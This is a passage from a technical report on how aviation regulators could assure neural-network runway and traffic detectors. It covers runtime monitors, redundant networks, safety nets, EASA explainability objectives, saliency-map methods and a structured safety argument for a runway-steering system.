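PilotEye supplements the pilot's lookout and existing traffic warnings, but its approval would be an important precedent because an authority would have accepted evidence about a learned vision system at level C. Some of that evidence might also apply to runway detection, since Daedalean uses the same combination of network and tracker to find runways and traffic. But PilotEye has no equivalent of the runway extractor, so an applicant would have to show separately that the six numbers used for landing guidance are accurate enough.

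## Monitors and backup systems around the network

Developers have less to prove about a runway detector when a pilot is there to catch its errors. Other equipment can also catch some of them. A monitor checks the network's inputs or outputs during the flight and withholds the guidance if something looks wrong, and a backup then takes over. The network can be less reliable than the whole system has to be, provided that the monitor catches the network's errors and the aircraft can manage without its guidance.

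### Detecting images unlike the training data

Every performance guarantee assumes that the images in flight resemble those used in development. Cima and colleagues call checking this assumption an essential prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) likewise list detecting inputs unlike the development data among the requirements of a safety case for an autonomous system. This check is very important for Daedalean's runway extractor, which outputs six numbers even for a picture of a motorway.

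Some checks need no machine learning. Balduzzi and colleagues describe two that they wrote as ordinary software:

- **Position.** A rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors shows whether the aircraft is inside the ODD. With a runway database, it also shows whether the camera could be seeing a runway at all.
- **Image quality.** The software measures properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and rejects an image if any of them is outside the range in the requirements or in the development data.

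These checks would not reject a sharp, well-lit picture of a road close to an airport. For such cases, the system also uses the extractor's own uncertainty. It expresses the combined uncertainty of the extractor's four networks as a table of variances and covariances, V, for the six outputs. Some outputs are in pixels and others in degrees, so each entry is divided by typical values from training:

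*S*ᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ)

where σᵢ is the typical standard deviation of output *i* on the training images. The out-of-distribution score is the size (matrix norm) of *S*. With a single output, a typical standard deviation of 2 pixels and a new crop for which the networks give 6 pixels, the score would be (6/2)² = 9. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the crop.

The threshold must be low enough to reject false detections but high enough to accept usable pictures of runways. Balduzzi and colleagues tested several thresholds on their validation images and on crops that the detector had wrongly identified as containing a runway during flight. They express each threshold as a multiple of the 99th percentile of the training scores.

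| Threshold | Recall | Precision | False crops accepted, if the test has equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% | 14% |

Recall here must mean the share of valid crops that the monitor accepts, and precision the share of accepted crops that are valid. The study's text suggests that recall is instead the share of bad inputs the monitor catches, but that share would fall as the threshold rises. The last column follows from the other two and depends on the mix of images. If the test had ten times as many valid crops as false ones, the monitor would accept 14% of the false ones at the chosen threshold.

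At the chosen threshold, the monitor wrongly rejects 3.6% of valid crops, or about 19 of the 540 images in a 90-second approach. These rejections are unlikely to be spread evenly, because the study's examples of them show runways that are very far away, very close or hard to see. A rejection far from the runway only delays the start of guidance, but one close to the runway interrupts a landing.

The false crops all came from the detector's mistakes in flight, so the test provides little evidence about snow, a cracked lens or an airport in a kind of landscape missing from the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar environments and damaged images in such a test. They point out that these images are cheaper to collect than training data because they need no labels.

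### Checking the runway's corners against each other

A large uncertainty estimate is a useful warning only if the network's estimates are accurate. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) worked on this problem at Stanford with Airbus's A³ unit in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Their network locates the four corners of the runway and estimates a standard deviation for each corner's horizontal and vertical coordinates. It makes new uncertainty estimates for every image, whereas conformal prediction sets its margins from calibration images before the flight.

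During training, the network minimises a quantity that, for one coordinate with error *e* and stated standard deviation σ, amounts to

*e*²/(2σ²) + ln σ

For an error of 4 pixels, the loss is 8.0 if the network predicts a standard deviation of 1 pixel, 1.9 if it predicts 4 pixels and 2.8 if it predicts 16 pixels. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted uncertainty matches the size of the network's errors.

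The network locates a corner by scoring each cell of a coarse grid laid over the image, then averaging the cell positions weighted by those scores. This average can fall between cells, so it can be more precise than the grid. Valentin and colleagues compared this method with a standard output layer on 1,261 validation images from LARD, each cropped to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Base network | Mean error, standard output layer | Mean error, weighted average |
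|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

All the versions ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The team examined the stated uncertainties for ResNet18. These were typically about 1 pixel and slightly too small, so the team suggests enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

These are good results, but the team split the LARD training images at random. LARD has hundreds of images of each runway, so nearly every runway in the validation set must also have been in the training set. The results don't show whether the uncertainties are still correct at a new airport, where Daedalean's uncertainties were far too small.

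Valentin and colleagues accept that a network can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images, so they add a check borrowed from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the time. If it receives more, it can test whether all the signals agree on one position, and raise an alarm if they don't. The runway version works as follows:

1. The network outputs the four corners, which makes eight coordinates.
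2. A program finds the pose that best fits them, giving less weight to uncertain corners. A pose has six unknowns, so two of the eight coordinates are redundant.
3. From this pose and the known dimensions of the runway, the program calculates where the corners should appear.
4. It divides each difference between the calculated and the detected coordinates by the stated standard deviation, then squares and adds up the results. (The full method also corrects for how the fit itself affects the differences.)
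5. If the total exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the whole set of corners.

If the errors are normal and the uncertainties correct, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds *t* by chance is e^(−*t*/2). A threshold of 13.8 gives a false alarm on one image in 1,000. With 540 independent images per approach, 42% of approaches would have at least one false alarm. Limiting false alarms to one approach in 1,000 needs a threshold of about 26, so an error must be larger before the check catches it. The 20% correction matters because, if the true errors are 20% larger than stated, a threshold of 13.8 gives about eight times as many false alarms.

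To test fault detection, the team simulated an error the network sometimes makes, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. They applied this error to every validation image, and the totals were clearly separate from those of the unaltered predictions. They published a plot of the results but no detection rate, and they tested only one size and type of error.

Many other errors would pass the check. If all four corners shift sideways by the same amount, the result looks like a runway seen from a slightly different heading. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that detection gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and is impossible if they are perfectly correlated. More generally, because only two coordinates are redundant, a wrong pose can fit most combinations of small errors.

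Even the simulated fault should be hard to detect from far away. If both far corners appear too low in the image, a different height and pitch can explain it. The main remaining clue is that the corners are too far apart for the far end of the runway. With a focal length of 2,500 pixels and a runway 30 metres wide and 2,000 metres long, the difference in spacing is less than half a pixel from two nautical miles. The clear separation in the test may therefore depend on the distances and runways in the dataset, so a developer should report detection rates by distance. Adding four painted markings to the corners would also help, by raising the number of redundant coordinates from two to ten.

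### Two different networks and a comparison

A developer can also run two networks and use their output only when they agree. The best-documented example is a system that reads airport signs during taxiing. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes its first version, in which a single network found each sign and classified it by colour, and ordinary text-recognition software read the words. Level D was enough for this version because it informs a pilot who can also see the signs.

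*Runway Sign Classifier* describes a version that can warn the crew or brake automatically, for instance if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. That use requires level C. The designers relied on a principle from conventional aircraft design that two independent and dissimilar components can each be developed to a lower level if a monitor compares them. Each network stays at level D, while the system reaches level C.

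| Component | Design |
|---|---|
| Camera and image preparation | Conventional hardware and software, outside the study |
| Network 1 | YOLOv2, in MATLAB, with images from the FlightGear simulator |
| Network 2 | Faster R-CNN, in Python, with images from the X-Plane simulator |
| Safety monitor | Compares the sign type and the boxes, and marks the output invalid if they differ too much |

The requirements also call for different developers, testers and computer hardware for the two networks. When the networks agree, the system uses the output of Network 1.

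The study examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. The designers met 14 directly and covered four more by testing the networks on an ordinary computer instead of on the aircraft's hardware. For the other five, they argued that the architecture makes up for what a network cannot provide, such as traceability and structural coverage. An authority would have to accept that argument, and EASA might not, since it doesn't allow less rigour for a network just because it is one part of a larger system.

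The boxes agree if their overlap is at least 32%. The designers chose this figure so that the output would be available more than 95% of the time. The test is loose, because two boxes of equal size can be offset sideways by half their width and still pass. That may be enough to confirm that both networks have found the same sign. But half the width of a 45-metre runway is over 22 metres, so a runway detector used for landing guidance would need a much stricter test, which would reject more images.

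The two networks are also less independent than their separate simulators suggest, because both datasets follow the same list of requirements, which names three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. If the list leaves out a condition, neither network is trained on it. The safety argument depends on how often both networks are wrong in the same way. The study does not measure this, although it does report how closely the networks' boxes agree.

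### Safety nets

A safety net gives a much stronger guarantee, but only for a limited kind of problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) applies the idea to systems that tell a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers have already calculated a table of the right advice for every combination of inputs, such as distance, direction and time to the closest approach. The full table needs at least 4 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

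As a backup, engineers run the network on every entry in the original table and save each one it gets wrong, with the correct answer, in a small table of exceptions. In flight, the software checks the exceptions first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

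| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.5 MB | 221 MB |

The combined system gives the table's answer for every entry, so a poor network only makes the table of exceptions longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's requirement for a generalisation bound (LM-04) with a gap of exactly zero. They are right to train and test on the same data, normally a serious mistake, because the aim is to compress a complete set of known answers and no new cases can arise.

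Real flights produce values between the table's entries. In the system that advises turns, the two largest distances are 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so the software treats an aircraft 51,000 feet away as if it were at 48,000. The guarantee covers neither the effect of this rounding nor errors in the original table. The full collision-avoidance systems would need many more entries, so their safety nets would be considerably larger.

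A safety net needs a table of correct answers, and nobody has one for a runway detector's images. The runway extractor's input contains 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers. If each can take 256 values, there are about 10^118,000 possible images, and a person would have to label each one. Saving only the known mistakes wouldn't help either, because the next image of the same runway would differ from the saved one in thousands of pixels and so wouldn't match it. Safety nets are better suited to networks that replace an existing calculation that has only a few inputs.

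### When the monitor has the same blind spots

A monitor trained on the same images as the network may fail on the same inputs. Daedalean's uncertainty-based score has this weakness. On runways left out of training, the partly trained extractor's errors were much larger than its predicted uncertainties, so a score based on them would have been too low.

The best reply is to use monitors that don't depend on the training data. The position check, the image-quality limits and the corner check all rely on geometry or simple measurements. They have blind spots too, but different ones. For example, a taxiway with similar proportions to the runway could pass the corner check, but a good satellite position would show that the aircraft was lined up with the wrong strip. Components can still fail together if they share data or conditions. The corner check and the pose calculation use the same runway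 database, and multiple cameras, as in the three-camera design that Paul and colleagues studied, all look through the same fog.

Simple monitors also have a regulatory advantage. In Daedalean's assessment, monitoring, like guidance, needs level A when there is no pilot. A learned monitor would then be subject to the same EASA limit as a learned detector, while conventional software would not.

### False alarms close to the ground

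Withdrawing the guidance is safe only if the aircraft has a fallback. At 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, a light aircraft on a normal descent is about 45 metres up and 16 seconds from the runway. A pilot who can see the runway continues the landing, but an automatic system has to climb away and try again. It cannot do that if the engine has failed, which is one of the emergencies such systems are meant for.

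Balduzzi and colleagues rate false alarms as minor even without a pilot, but they assume that "an alternate landing method exists". If satellite navigation is also unavailable, that assumption fails and the rating should be higher.

False alarms can also greatly outnumber real ones. Suppose the guidance is wrong on one approach in 10,000 and the monitor always detects the error, but it also raises a false alarm on one approach in 100. Then only about one alarm in 101 is real, and pilots may learn to ignore the alarms.

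Developers can reduce the problem by making the monitor strict far from the runway, where going around is easy, and more tolerant close to it. The system can also continue briefly on its last good estimate. Daedalean's filter does this when it loses the runway, and a separate function uses the last known position to decide whether to abandon the landing. But a monitor that is more tolerant near the ground also lets through more wrong guidance there, so the developer has to compare the two risks for each stage of the approach, using measured rates for both.

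### Whether a good backup makes the network unnecessary

An operator might ask why it should pay for a network if a backup can already land the aircraft safely. This objection is strong for an aircraft that always has an Instrument Landing System or precise satellite guidance, because the camera would add cost and its false alarms could interrupt good landings.

The objection is weaker when the backup does an easier job than the network. A satellite position accurate to 50 metres cannot guide an aircraft onto a runway 30 metres wide, but it can show that the camera is tracking a river half a kilometre away. A backup that only makes the aircraft climb away also needs much less precision than one that lands it. Two independent channels can also together meet a target that neither could meet alone.

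None of this helps if the satellite signal is lost, the pilot is unconscious and the airfield has no radio beams. The network is then the only source of guidance, so the aircraft has nothing to fall back on if a monitor reports a fault. For that use, the developer has to show that the network itself is reliable enough.

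## Explaining a learned detector to a regulator

When no monitor or backup can catch the network's errors, the developer needs other grounds for trusting the network. The developer can explain how it reaches its outputs, so that engineers can judge whether it would work at airports where it hasn't been tested. Or the developer can leave the network unexplained and argue step by step that the aircraft is safe with it on board. EASA asks for some explanation as well as evidence of performance. A GE team working for the FAA has tried the second approach on a system that steers an aircraft along the runway.

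### Different explanations for engineers and pilots

Explainability means giving people understandable and reliable information about how a system produced its output. Whether an explanation is understandable depends on its audience. An engineer investigating a missed runway wants to know which part of the image caused the error. A pilot seconds from the runway has no time for that and needs to know whether to follow the guidance.

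Issue 2 of EASA's non-binding concept paper therefore treats the two separately. It lists nine objectives for "development and post-operations" explainability, which is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. The runway examples below are illustrations.

| Objective | What the developer should do | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people, other than end users, who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Training engineers, certification staff, investigators |
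| EXP-02 | State what each of them needs explained | Whether the detector relies on the runway or its surroundings |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods of explanation | Saliency maps for every missed runway |
| EXP-04 | Give a level of confidence with the output | A standard deviation for the threshold's position |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are inside the ODD | Detect that the sun is too low |
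| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within performance limits | Detect that the threshold has jumped 200 metres between pictures |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence is within limits | Withhold guidance when the standard deviation is too large |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | Store the time and cause of each warning |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain behaviour after a flight | Store the images, the outputs and the pilot's selections |

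Only EXP-01 to EXP-03 deal directly with why the network behaves as it does. A developer could use uncertainty estimates and monitors to meet EXP-04 to EXP-08 and still not know which image features the network uses to detect a runway.

EASA expects the explanations under EXP-02 to serve at least three purposes: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, finding bias that remains in the model, and showing that the model has no unintended behaviour. The third is very ambitious, since no current method can show what a network would do with every possible image. EASA sets no measure of success for any of the three.

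The methods can explain either the whole network or a single output. Engineers can explain the whole network by finding the images that make a particular unit respond most strongly. If these all show painted threshold stripes, the unit probably detects stripes. Engineers can explain a single output with a saliency map, a picture showing which parts of an image most affected that output. EASA takes its list of methods from its second project with Daedalean and describes the list as illustrative.

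Issue 2 places "operational" explainability, the kind meant for pilots, in its human factors chapter, alongside interface design and error handling. The monitors can supply much of the explanation a pilot needs. An outline over the camera picture shows which strip the system has identified as the runway, so a pilot can quickly see if it is a taxiway. A message such as "No guidance: sun too low" gives a reason the pilot can act on. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA wrote that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

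### What accident investigators need

EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data. Operators can check that their crews are using the system safely, developers can look for unexpected behaviour across many flights, and accident investigators can reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue until the system stops.

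For a runway detector, the difficult choice is how much of each image to keep. At one byte per pixel, the 540 full images from a 90-second approach with Daedalean's camera would take up about 6.6 gigabytes before compression, while the small colour crops that go to the runway extractor would take up only about 27 megabytes. But if the detector had put its box around a road, the crops would show the road and not the runway it missed. Investigators would need at least some of the full images to see both.

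A frozen network gives the same outputs for the same images, so investigators could reproduce the error and then alter the images to find its cause. They cannot do this with a pilot's memory of an approach. Reproducing the error only works if the recording preserves the images accurately, because heavy compression could remove the detail that misled the network.

### How EASA's approach has changed

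EASA made explainability a separate "building block" in its first AI roadmap and gave it its own chapter in Issue 1 of the concept paper. Its purpose was not yet settled. Cima and colleagues noted that "explainability" and "interpretability" had many meanings, some of them conflicting, and set out to find which gaps in learning assurance, "if any", such techniques could fill.

Issue 2 split the chapter, moving the part for engineers and authorities into AI assurance, next to learning assurance, and the part for pilots into human factors. EASA now considers learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" otherwise. This order makes sense because an explanation of why a detector chose a particular strip is of little use until someone has established how often the detector is right. EASA also accepts that the W-shaped process may not make the inside of a complex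 network transparent enough.

The proposed rules in NPA 2025-07 connect explainability to the AI Act. EASA wrote them in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include transparency and human oversight. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the framework's key elements. Waller's slides show one small change, which moves a point about how people interact with AI from the ethics assessment to the explainability objectives.

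Proposed Issue 3 still divides explainability by audience, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. Operational explainability gives end users the right information, at the right level of detail, at the right time. Development explainability gives engineers, certification staff and investigators a deeper technical view. The draft also covers flights with no human user present. Nobody on such a flight can read an explanation in time to act on it, so the explanations before approval and the recordings afterwards matter more.

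### How to make a saliency map

The simplest method treats the network as a sealed box and hides one part of the image at a time. For an extractor that receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original crop and record its outputs, such as the position of the threshold.
2. Divide the crop into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 256 patches.
3. Replace one patch with plain grey or a blurred copy of itself, and run the network again.
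4. Record how far the output has moved.
5. Restore the patch and repeat for the others.
6. Colour each patch according to the size of the change, and lay the colours over the picture.

For output *i* and patch *p*, the value on the map is

*S*ᵢ(*p*) = |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*ₚ)|

where *x* is the original crop and *x*ₚ is the crop with that patch hidden. If hiding the left end of the threshold moves the estimated threshold by 4 pixels and hiding a group of trees moves it by 0.1, the network relied far more on the runway than on the trees. Each output needs its own map, because the network may use the sidelines for one number and the painted stripes for another.

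At 5 milliseconds each, the 257 runs take about 1.3 seconds, which is fast enough for thousands of test images but too slow for six images a second in flight.

The size and fill of the patches affect the result. Large patches hide the runway and its surroundings together, while small ones may hide too little to have any effect. A grey square on a runway is also an unusual object with sharp edges, so the output may change because the network reacts to the square rather than to the loss of information.

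Balduzzi and colleagues' study for the FAA included saliency maps for the Daedalean network on images from Brno, Buochs and Florida. These maps can reveal problems at those locations, but they cannot rule out problems at an airport with different surroundings.

### Hiding several patches at once

Hiding patches one at a time can give a misleading map when two parts of the image carry the same information. Suppose a detector gives a confidence of 0.9 if either end of the runway threshold is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. Hiding one end alone doesn't change the confidence, because the other is still visible. The map therefore gives both ends a value of zero, although they are the only parts of the image the detector uses.

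A method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) reduces this problem by hiding many random combinations of patches. It then fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the network near the original image:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The weights *w* show how much each patch contributes. LIME chooses the weights to make the squared differences from the network's real outputs as small as possible, giving more influence to altered images that are closer to the original.

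In the example, the confidence is 0.9 when at least one end of the threshold is visible and 0.1 when neither is. If all four combinations count equally, the best fit gives each end a weight of 0.4. These weights show that both ends matter, but not that either one is enough. With both ends visible, the weighted sum also gives 1.1, which is impossible for a confidence. LIME explains a simplified copy of the network, so a developer should report how well the copy matches the original. BE-LIME applies this approach to runway detection.

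### What a convincing map leaves out

A map shows where a network gets its information, but it can look right even when the network uses that information incorrectly. For example, adding ten pixels to every threshold position that a good extractor outputs leaves its map unchanged, because the formula for the map subtracts one output from another and the ten pixels cancel. If these are pixels in the camera's image, then at a distance of two nautical miles the faulty extractor misplaces the threshold by roughly 260 metres along the runway.

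People can also read too much into a map. A bright patch on the threshold might mean that the network recognises the painted stripes, or only that it responds to strong contrast, which also occurs at the edge of a car park. One useful check is to make the same maps using a network with random weights. If the maps still highlight the runway, they reflect the image and the mapping method more than anything the network has learned.

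Despite these faults, saliency maps can help developers find shortcuts that don't show up in test scores. Suppose a network has learned to locate the runway threshold at one airport from a hangar beside it. It scores well on every image from that airport, including those held back for testing, but the map shows a bright patch on the hangar. *Explainable AI* (2026) recommends saliency maps for checking whether a system relies on physically meaningful features or on coincidences in its data. The developer can then add images of other airports or remove the hangar from some of the rendered images.

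A network can sometimes validly rely on a runway's surroundings. The vanishing point of a level runway lies on the horizon, so using the horizon to find it is geometrically sound. But this could cause errors where hills hide the true horizon. Someone who understands both the geometry and the operational design domain has to decide which uses of the surroundings are acceptable.

A more fundamental objection is that each map explains one image, whereas certification covers the whole ODD. Developers can partly overcome this by measuring many maps. For each test image, a program could add up the saliency inside the runway's outline and divide it by the total. If the share is normally about 80% but only 30% on snowy images, engineers know to investigate the snowy images. A pattern across the test set is much better evidence than a few selected pictures. But it still covers only images the developer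 has, and an unseen airport may have a different hangar that misleads the detector.

### An argument that leaves the network unexplained

The alternative is a structured argument for the safety of the system, in which the developer states a claim, lists the premises that would make it true and attaches evidence to each. The FAA and NASA are considering a version built on three Overarching Properties as an alternative means of compliance for software that existing standards do not suit. Paul and colleagues give the definitions as follows:

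- **Intent:** the intended behaviour, as the developer has defined it, is correct and complete compared with the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what that definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

For the landing-gear warning used earlier to explain DO-178C, intent would mean engineers had chosen the right altitude for the horn. Correctness would mean the horn sounds at that altitude. Innocuity would rule out the old branch of code that silences the horn at high speed. None of these properties requires anyone to understand how the product works inside, which makes them attractive for neural networks.

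GE's team had already applied the approach to a level D system. For a harder test, they used their hypothetical level A system, which steers the aircraft along the centreline after touchdown. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera has its own perception unit, with a neural network and a filter that rejects abnormal images. The network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft and the runway. The flight management system, the aircraft's navigation computer, combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

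The team chose this system from four candidates by scoring each against weighted criteria. Publishability and the complexity of the AI had the highest weights, and existing verification evidence had a weight of zero. The study therefore mainly tests how to build the argument, not whether a particular network is safe.

### From the hazards to the requirements

Paul and colleagues started with what could go wrong for the aircraft and worked down to the network:

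| Part of the system | Failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Steering is lost | Catastrophic |
| Whole system | Steering is wrong | Catastrophic |
| Perception units | All three stop giving data | Steering may be lost |
| Perception units | Their combined data are dangerously misleading | Steering may be wrong |
| One network | Ordinary noise or distortion, missing from the training data, upsets it | It gives a wrong position or angle |
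| One network | The input has changed, for example after a camera replacement | The filter rejects the image and the network gives no output |

Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive. Any trained network will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal image it has not seen before, even if its developers did everything correctly. They count such an error as a failure of the network whenever it could contribute to an accident. This definition is strict, but it prevents developers from dismissing a dangerous error as normal for machine learning.

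The team then wrote requirements. The system and its network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway. The training data must include "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. The flight management system must announce a failure when the estimates from all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row.

Even these few requirements have a problem with intent. They cover the angle but not the sideways distance, although the system needs both. An aircraft can be parallel to the centreline with its wheels off the runway. The requirements also set no tolerance, so a tester could not tell whether a 2-degree error passes. Paul and colleagues present the requirements as examples, and a real applicant would have to complete them before claiming that they capture the intended behaviour.

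### The three claims

The premises for intent are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the development data suit the foreseeable conditions. The data are included because a network's training images partly serve as its detailed requirements. If no image shows snow, nobody has fully specified what the network should do in snow, even if the ODD includes snow.

The evidence for correctness comes from testing. The development and qualification teams must be separate and use separate data, so that neither can fit its work to the other's images. The qualification team tests the network after training and optimisation, then again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. Paul and colleagues argue that these two stages are enough to show correctness if all the other premises hold.

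Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can point to a group of weights and say that no requirement calls for it. The team avoids the problem with an indirect argument:

1. The safety assessment identifies every way in which the network or its filter could contribute to an unacceptable outcome.
2. A requirement on the perception unit, or on the equipment that receives its output, deals with each of them.
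3. Suppose some unneeded part of the network could still cause an unacceptable outcome. It would then be a failure that the assessment had missed or that no requirement covered, which contradicts the first two steps.

The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the first step. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that an assessment has found every failure. This is true even of their small example, whose network receives only 128 brightness values. If each value can take 256 levels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs.

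### Following one premise to its evidence

The second step of the innocuity argument requires a remedy for each failure. When a network fails because of noise or distortion, the remedy is the requirement on the training data. To support that remedy, an applicant would need a list of the variations that matter, proof that the data contain them, and test results showing that the network works correctly when they occur.

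The study doesn't include such a list. Paul and colleagues define foreseeable conditions as including all known normal and abnormal ones, so the list for a real aircraft would have to cover rain, snow, worn paint, runway lights and dirt on the lens, at every runway where the aircraft might land.

The data fall far short of that. They show one simulated runway in four kinds of light, all from a camera on the right wing, while the design has cameras in three places. The centreline appears at a different angle and position in images from the nose camera, so a network trained on the wing images could not simply be reused there. The evidence covers at most one of the three perception units.

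The network trained on all four kinds of light had a much larger error at night than by day, even though a quarter of its training images showed night. A developer can therefore meet the requirement for night images and still have a network that performs poorly at night. Each requirement on the training data needs a numerical performance requirement for the same conditions.

The word "known" leaves a further gap, since the data could contain every variation on the list and still miss the ones nobody had thought of. Paul and colleagues describe other researchers who attach "defeaters" to such arguments. A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a premise, and the developer has to answer it. An obvious one here would be that the list omits a condition that makes the network perform worse, and no published evidence rebuts it.

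The team says that judging the quality of this requirement is outside the scope of its study, and its method leaves applicants to decide how to show that each premise holds. That is reasonable for a hypothetical system. But because the evidence for the premise does not exist, the study shows what a level A argument could look like, not that anyone can complete one.

### What happens when the three networks disagree

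No requirement on the training data will prevent every wrong output, so the innocuity argument also relies on comparing the three units. Like any redundancy, this comparison is much weaker if the units fail together. Darkness affects all three cameras, and two networks that make the same mistake will agree, so the rule that requires all three to disagree may never apply.

The ten-cycle delay also matters, but how much depends on the length of a cycle, which the study does not specify. The images in its dataset are one second apart. At one cycle a second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres a second and pointing 2 degrees off the centreline would cover 600 metres during the delay and move 21 metres sideways, almost enough to take its centre off a runway 45 metres wide. At six cycles a second, the delay would be under two seconds and the sideways movement 3.5 metres.

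A prompt announcement lets a human supervisor take over, but in the version without a supervisor it only replaces wrong steering with no steering, and the hazard assessment rates both as catastrophic. A complete argument would need another way to keep the aircraft on the runway, such as satellite guidance or a conventional program that follows the painted centreline. With the current argument, an inspector can at least find this gap by tracing the hazard to the requirement and seeing that nothing comes after it.

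### Whether approval needs an explanation

The dispute comes from the problem of traceability. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that no requirements document specifies a network's weights, and people disagree about whether an explanation has to make up for this.

The case for requiring an explanation is that tests cover only a sample of the conditions a detector will meet. Two detectors could have identical scores at 130 airports even though one finds the painted markings and the other finds the border between grey tarmac and green grass. They may perform very differently at a desert airport, and an explanation could warn of this before anyone flies there. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) reports that, across several kinds of data and model, checking both predictions and explanations revealed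 failures that checking predictions alone had missed. It concludes that certification needs evidence about how a model decides. The paper is not about aviation, so it supports the general argument more than any particular requirement for runway detectors.

Explanations also help after an accident. If investigators know only that the detector identified the wrong strip as the runway, the authority may have to ground every aircraft that uses the detector. If they can show that fresh white paint on a taxiway caused the error, the authority can instead restrict flights into the affected airports while the developer corrects the fault.

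On the other hand, passengers' safety depends on what the detector does, which a developer can measure directly. None of the six characteristics for which the FAA expects evidence is an explanation of the network's reasoning. Explanations can also mislead. A map that looks sensible may persuade an inspector to accept a detector with a constant ten-pixel error, which a simple accuracy test would have caught. This is a better argument than the extreme one that *Explainable AI* mentions, that a perfect model would need no explanation because it would never fail. The extreme argument settles little because no runway detector is perfect.

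The two positions are closer in practice than this suggests. EASA wants explanations in addition to measured performance, and Paul and colleagues list the use of "some degree of design explainability" in their arguments as an open question. The balance between explanation and measurement should depend on the assurance level. At level C or D, with a pilot watching, good measurements at many unseen airports can provide most of the evidence, and saliency maps are mainly a tool for finding faults. At level A, no feasible number of test flights can demonstrate the required failure rate, so the developer needs a reason to believe the results extend to untested conditions. An explanation could provide that reason if it showed that the network computes the runway's position by a sound method. Saliency maps can't provide it because they show only where the information comes from.

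Developers can avoid part of the dispute by how they design the system. Daedalean's network outputs an outline of the runway, and a conventional formula turns that outline into a position, so only the step from picture to outline remains unexplained.

An explanation is most useful when it leads to a testable prediction. If saliency maps suggest that a detector ignores the buildings around a runway, engineers can render the same approach with the buildings removed, moved or replaced by forest. The estimated position of the runway threshold should stay within tolerance. If it moves too far, the explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the engineers have found a weakness. If it stays in place at hundreds of runways, the authority has evidence about the detector's behaviour that does not depend on trusting the saliency maps.
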